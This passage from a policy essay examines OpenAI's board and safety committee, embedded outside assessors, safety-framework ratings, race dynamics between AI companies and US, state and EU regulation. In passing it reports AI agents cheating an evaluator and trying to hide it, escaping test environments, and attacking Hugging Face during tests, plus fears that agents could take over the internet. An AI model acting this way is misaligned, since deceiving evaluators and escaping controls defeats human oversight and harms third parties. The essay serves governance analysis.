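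- whether the Foundation's powers, and the SSC's contractual rights, would survive a stock market listing
- whether OpenAI still stands by its old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first

The coalition also wants to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and it asked for the written resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority.

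OpenAI could answer some of these requests quickly. Publishing the resolution, or the contract clause that defines the committee's approval right, would not help hackers and would reveal little to competitors. A full account of the July incident is riskier to publish because it might describe weaknesses that OpenAI has not finished fixing. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a sensible rule for such cases that a company can keep a record's contents secret but never its existence. The SSC could then say that it had reviewed an incident on a certain date and ordered changes, without describing the changes.

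The 2025 agreements require the annual report, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published it by early December. The report could be the most useful disclosure under the agreements because it will be repeated every year. If OpenAI gives the number of SSC reviews, delays and staff each time, outsiders can notice when one of them drops. A general description of the committee's "robust processes" would be of very little use.

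Critics have produced their own assessments. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also concludes that OpenAI has dismantled its safety teams, counting four in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness.

Anyone can check the critics' verdict on the board by counting directors, but their verdict on safety is less certain. They list the Preparedness team as dissolved, which OpenAI denies, and even if the team was closed, its work may have continued. They also write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission first, so they were unlikely to judge it generously. Still, they had little other evidence, because outsiders can see team names and departures but not the quality of the work. The Federal Trade Commission may learn more, since on 14 October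 it demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's most serious attempt to let outsiders check its work began in November 2026. After Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four organisations that would take part. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company to test its models and safeguards.

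| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
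| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

METR's questions could have been useful before July, when OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and misread them. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

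#### What the assessors can see

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

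These terms are stricter in one respect than those of a financial audit. Companies pay their financial auditors, but Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space.

#### Who settles disputes and controls publication

Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI go first to a contact person at the company. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, and it can also approach the SSC directly. This arrangement is sound for disputes with managers but would work less well if the assessors' complaint were about the SSC itself.

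Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under Apollo's slightly different terms, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

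Both organisations can say publicly when these limits affected their conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the deal. It gives OpenAI a reason to confirm anything harmless, because if Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said, readers will suspect it is hiding something damaging. This reason is weaker for trade secrets, because a company with nothing damaging to hide would withhold those too.

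The SSC will get Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This may matter more than anything the public reads, because it gives directors a second source of information about OpenAI's safety tests, from people whose careers do not depend on OpenAI's managers. But none of the four assessors has the job of finding out what the committee does with such a report. If the SSC published a dated response to each main finding, saying whether it had ordered a change, outsiders would learn something about the board as well as the models.

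#### Narrower than promised

Several safety researchers think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

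The restriction on conversations is the most damaging. Employees know which tests they never ran and which results surprised them, and an outsider can hardly request a document without knowing it exists. If the company must be told before an engineer talks to an assessor, the engineer will probably say nothing, especially after the dismissals in October.

OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There are also decent reasons to start small, since each extra person with full access adds to the risk of leaks. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable".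 Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but worries that OpenAI is quietly retreating from the larger pledge. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

Rosenbacke and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if outsiders had full access. They distinguish an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can also order a halt. Bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, have a known series of steps from a question to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. OpenAI's assessors, at least at Transluce, have something like the first two, but the power to stop anything stays with the company and the SSC.

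Outside checks can also lag behind new releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Apollo's assessment will last four months, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Some of Apollo's findings may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced, though they could still be valuable if OpenAI uses the same training methods for newer models.

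Outside evaluators can have an effect without the power to stop a model. In November METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR notes that the findings led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted that reaction, which suggests that an assessor with enough access can publish findings that are awkward for the company.

### How other companies compare

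Outsiders can also compare what companies promise in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), using 65 weighted criteria they drew from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance makes up a quarter of the total. It covers who decides and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

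| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

The median governance score across all twelve companies was 20%. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of the others would have scored 75%, so the low scores are not the result of standards that no company meets. G42, an Emirati company, came second with 38%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

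OpenAI's 90% for its board committee reflects a clear written statement that the SSC can demand information and that the board can reverse a decision. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote down, not whether they follow it or whether it works. A company whose directors never asked a question could earn the same score. The 0% for internal audit may be more informative, because OpenAI did not even commit in its framework to having anyone check.

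The scores are also becoming outdated. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic at least explained that change at length. In 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its framework's promises without a clear justification.

Different methods also produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% overall, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted research and other conduct as well as written policy. Anthropic does well in most rankings. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and Anthropic led in five of six areas. The same experts criticised its military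 work. Anthropic's lead is also relative, since Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) stressed that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with existential threats.

All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on one criterion because none had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes further than those frameworks, despite its restrictions. But it covers one assessor for four months, and OpenAI is not obliged to offer the same terms again.

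## What outside regulation must supply

Law can make voluntary arrangements such as OpenAI's embedded assessments much harder to abandon. It can also bind a company's competitors, which no board can do. Law offers at least one possible remedy for each weakness a board can have.

| Weakness | Possible legal remedy | Can a determined board fix it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Directors put investors first | A duty to the public that a public official can enforce | Partly, by changing the company's charter |
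| Bad news stops with managers | Compulsory incident reports, and protection for employees who speak up | Mostly |
| Directors lack time, expertise or staff | A minimum standard for the board's own risk staff | Yes, if the company pays |
| An order to stop does not hold | A regulator who can give the order or back the board's | Only if staff and investors accept it |
| Outsiders cannot check | Licensed auditors, and a public inspector to check them | Partly, by inviting assessors in |
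| Competitors carry on regardless | The same rule for every company | No |

### The problem no board can solve

Suppose that five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one board's oversight cuts its company's risk to zero, the total falls to 7.8%. But if the company has to slow down to achieve this, the other four may hurry to take its customers. If that raises their risk from 2% to 2.5% each, the total is back at 9.6%.

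The numbers are invented, but they show how directors could do everything right without making the public safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same argument about a company that pauses alone, which could lose years of work and its place at the frontier for nothing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long held a more hopeful view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This probably works when a practice costs a company less than losing good recruits. It seems less likely to persuade a competitor to give up three months of sales. Amodei now wants legislation as well.

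Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The illustrative table below shows how one company's payoff depends on what its competitor does. "Pacing" means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up.

| | Competitor paces | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 6 | 1 |
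| **Company races** | 8 | 3 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so both companies race and get 3 points each, although they would get 6 each if they both paced. A law that deducted more than 2 points from a company for racing would make pacing the better choice in both columns.

The payoffs might be different. An accident caused by racing could also hurt the company that raced, so racing while the other company paces might be worth only 5. Each company would then prefer to pace as long as the other did, and would mainly need proof that the other was pacing. Outside inspectors could supply that proof without heavy penalties. Much of the disagreement about how strict regulation must be is about which of these two situations the companies are in.

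Rival boards also cannot simply agree to slow down, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

National law has a similar limit, since it does not bind companies in other countries. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, a law could delay them by up to six months without putting them behind. An agreement with China would allow a longer delay, but each side would need to check the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites.

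### The September 2026 statements

In 2026, people inside the companies began to say publicly that they could not solve this problem alone. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, which did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

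Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on speed for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

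Other leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Altman's reply, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Elon Musk also agreed.

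These statements are fairly good evidence that competition is a real constraint and not just an excuse, because an executive who tells the public that the industry is moving too fast invites regulation and may alarm investors. The leaders of competing companies also agreed, which strengthens the evidence. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, so a slowdown might have protected its lead. But this does not explain why Altman, whose company was losing ground to Anthropic, would want one too.

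The statements are much weaker evidence of what the companies will do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is a little unfair, because the executives had argued that slowing down does not work if only one company does it. But they could have done more to show they meant it, such as publishing how long they would delay a model if their competitors did the same. OpenAI paused training later that month, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The release broke no promise, because Amodei had said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or progress.

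Karpf's larger objection is to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic partly agrees. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require companies to test frontier models and would let the government block unsafe ones.

### The case for regulation, and the objections

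Anderljung and Korinek (2024) drew this lesson from the OpenAI crisis before Toner and McCauley did. Less than two months after the crisis, they argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation was a useful first step but unlikely to be enough. They complained that constructing an apartment building received more public oversight than building a frontier model. They also wrote that it was unclear what the government could do even if it learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model.

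In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman argue that how much risk to accept in return for faster progress is a choice about values, and that company directors have no mandate to make it for everyone else. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers. Only a government can set a minimum standard for all companies, decide who pays for harm, and license the verifiers. A common standard also protects careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

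Critics of regulation raise several serious objections.

**Regulators know too little.** Officials have even less access to a company's research than its directors do, and AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government can. Anderljung and Korinek propose making the company prove that its model is safe enough, as drug makers must, so that officials have to find weaknesses in the company's argument rather than build their own. A regulator can also see several companies at once, which no single board can. An official who received reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents escaping their test environments would have spotted a pattern sooner than any of the three boards.

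**Companies may capture the regulator.** Recent American evidence mostly points to companies lobbying for weaker rules, though the usual fear is that large companies will ask for burdensome ones that keep small companies out. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, found that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI publicly asked for oversight while resisting it in state capitals. The risk of capture is a good reason to write the rules without the companies' help, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

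Law changes more slowly than frontier AI. Amodei has described the policy process as "slow and rickety". The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until two years later. By comparison, OpenAI's last two Astra releases were about two months apart. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting the required result in law and leaving the tests to a body that can update them, though that body would also need close supervision.

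**Rules can burden small firms.** Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* about laws that apply to any model above a fixed size. He estimates that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold each year, so a model that costs $100 million today might cost $1 million in two years, and a rule meant for large companies would then apply to start-ups. He would regulate companies instead of models. California and New York partly do this by reserving their main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small firms, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model from those duties.

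### Four ways to regulate

The simplest approach is for a government agency to approve models directly, as the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft. An agency can stop a release and apply the same standard to every developer. But it has to understand the technology well enough to judge it, and even an experienced agency can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before its two crashes.

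Licensed private verifiers are meant to solve the expertise problem. The government would set the goals and license several organisations to check whether companies meet them. In Hadfield and Freedman's version, the verifiers design and run the tests, and the government can take away a bad verifier's licence. Ball's version is voluntary. A company that signs up would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, which gives it a reason to join, but people harmed by that misuse might lose their best way of getting compensation.

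AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Arthur Andersen had much the same problem as Enron's auditor. The research on company accounts suggests that public inspection of the verifiers would help, and a regulator could also assign verifiers to companies so that neither chose the other.

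Lawmakers have started to adopt this model. In 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that allows the state to approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. House members introduced a federal bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill based on the same model, SB 813, failed.

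AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so it would have good reason to demand safer practices and charge careless companies more. But Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot set a price until the law establishes who is liable for what.

Insurance also works badly for the largest risks. The release in the earlier example had an expected cost to the world of $20 billion (a 1% chance of $2 trillion). If the law required $10 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out $100 million (1% of $10 billion), so even a perfectly calculated premium would reflect only 0.5% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance might therefore do very little to prevent a catastrophe, even if it did a lot to prevent data leaks.

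The fourth approach works through boards. Bank supervisors examine banks, tell directors what is wrong and can punish a bank that does not fix it, but they do not run the banks themselves. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in February 2018 from growing until it improved its governance and risk controls. The limit lasted until June 2025.

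A similar rule could forbid an AI company from starting a larger training run until its safety committee had its own staff and a working system for reporting incidents. This would have a big advantage over fining the company afterwards, because managers who wanted the company to grow would need a competent board, and some of the commercial pressure would then work in the directors' favour.

This approach still depends on a supervisor who is willing to act. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had found many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI supervisor that only checked whether a committee existed and met regularly would add paperwork without solving the problem that Caremark has.

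The White House has adopted the language of this approach but has not included the supervisor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

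### What the law requires in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety. In November, Amodei was still outlining what such a law might contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of development across the frontier. The binding rules come from states and the European Union.

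California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that lawmakers may choose bad rules if they act early or be too late if they wait, so California lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws.

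SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and to share those concerns with directors at least every three months. The company does not have to share a complaint with the director or officer accused in it. Sutskever had to arrange something similar in 2023, using a disappearing email. The provision does not require directors to act on a complaint, but it makes it much harder for them to claim they never heard it.

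SB 53 might still miss an event like the attack on Hugging Face. Most of its critical incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack hurt nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, so the attack may qualify. But a company's lawyers could argue that it doesn't, and a reporting rule should not leave so much room for argument about a case this serious.

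New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. They mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and leave release decisions to them.

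The EU's AI Act is stronger. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter make a body such as a board committee responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and give the people who manage that risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

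### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to review the framework at least once a year.

Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists several omissions:

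- The newer document has no commitment to stop development at the Critical level.
- The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, while under the newer one OpenAI "may" seek outside input.
- The Safety Advisory Group has less clearly defined responsibilities.
- The newer framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases.

OpenAI replies that the two documents have different purposes. When it published the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law required. The new framework is also broader in some ways. It covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and it counts an incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the older document's.

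The coalition's criticism is still mostly right, because the difference affects what a court can enforce. Under SB 53, California can fine OpenAI for breaking the framework it published to comply with the law. By putting its strictest promises in a separate document, OpenAI may have reduced the legal risk of breaking them. Any company would be tempted to do the same, since a law that punishes broken promises but sets few minimum standards rewards companies for promising less. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring certain promises, such as a commitment to halt at the Critical level.

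The framework gives OpenAI's main safety committee, the SSC, a surprisingly small role. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk. The SSC receives material changes to the framework "for oversight". The procedure for safety incidents includes telling "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, outside authorities, but it doesn't mention telling the SSC. OpenAI's unpublished incident plan may include that step. If it doesn't, a regulator could learn about an incident before the directors do.

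### What a fine is worth

A fine changes a company's behaviour only if the expected cost of breaking the rule is higher than the benefit. The table uses an illustrative revenue of $30 billion a year, which is about $57,000 a minute.

| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes |
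| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 18 minutes, then 53 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

Suppose that breaking a rule lets this company release a model a week early, and that the model adds 10% to that week's revenue, or about $58 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would be $900 million, so the company would lose money on average if it had more than about a 6% chance of paying it.

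This comparison makes the American laws look weaker than they are. One bad decision can involve several violations, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would bring unwelcome publicity and could force the company to hand over internal documents. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law also risk a Caremark claim. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, in Europe or elsewhere. Still, the state fines alone are too small to affect a decision about a major release. A fine set as a share of revenue would at least grow with the company.

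Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics have accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. If the attorney general published a finding, whichever way it went, other boards would learn how seriously to take the law.

### Federal power without a settled procedure

In the summer of 2026, the federal government showed that it could hold back a frontier model without an AI safety law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, because officials had decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

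These orders held, unlike the OpenAI board's 2023 decision. Employees could not reverse them by threatening to move to Microsoft, and the companies complied even though they presumably lost sales. The orders are the clearest evidence so far that a government can stop a company from going ahead, which boards have struggled to do.

But Nolan also describes the administration as acting "with few rules or transparency". Even the nature of the intervention is unclear, since Nolan reports that officials forced OpenAI to delay, while the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* describes a request. A company cannot tell in advance which capabilities will trigger a restriction, what evidence would lift it, or whether a competitor with White House connections would get the same treatment. The public also has no way to judge whether officials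 were too strict or too lenient.

A settled procedure could be simple. It could set out which test results trigger a review, name the official who decides, give that official a deadline, require written reasons and allow an appeal. Boards would benefit too, because directors who wanted to delay a model could show managers and investors that the government was likely to stop it anyway.

The procedure would also have to start before release. Officials concentrated on who could use GPT-5.6 once it was available, but one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of two models that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule covering only releases would not have applied to it.
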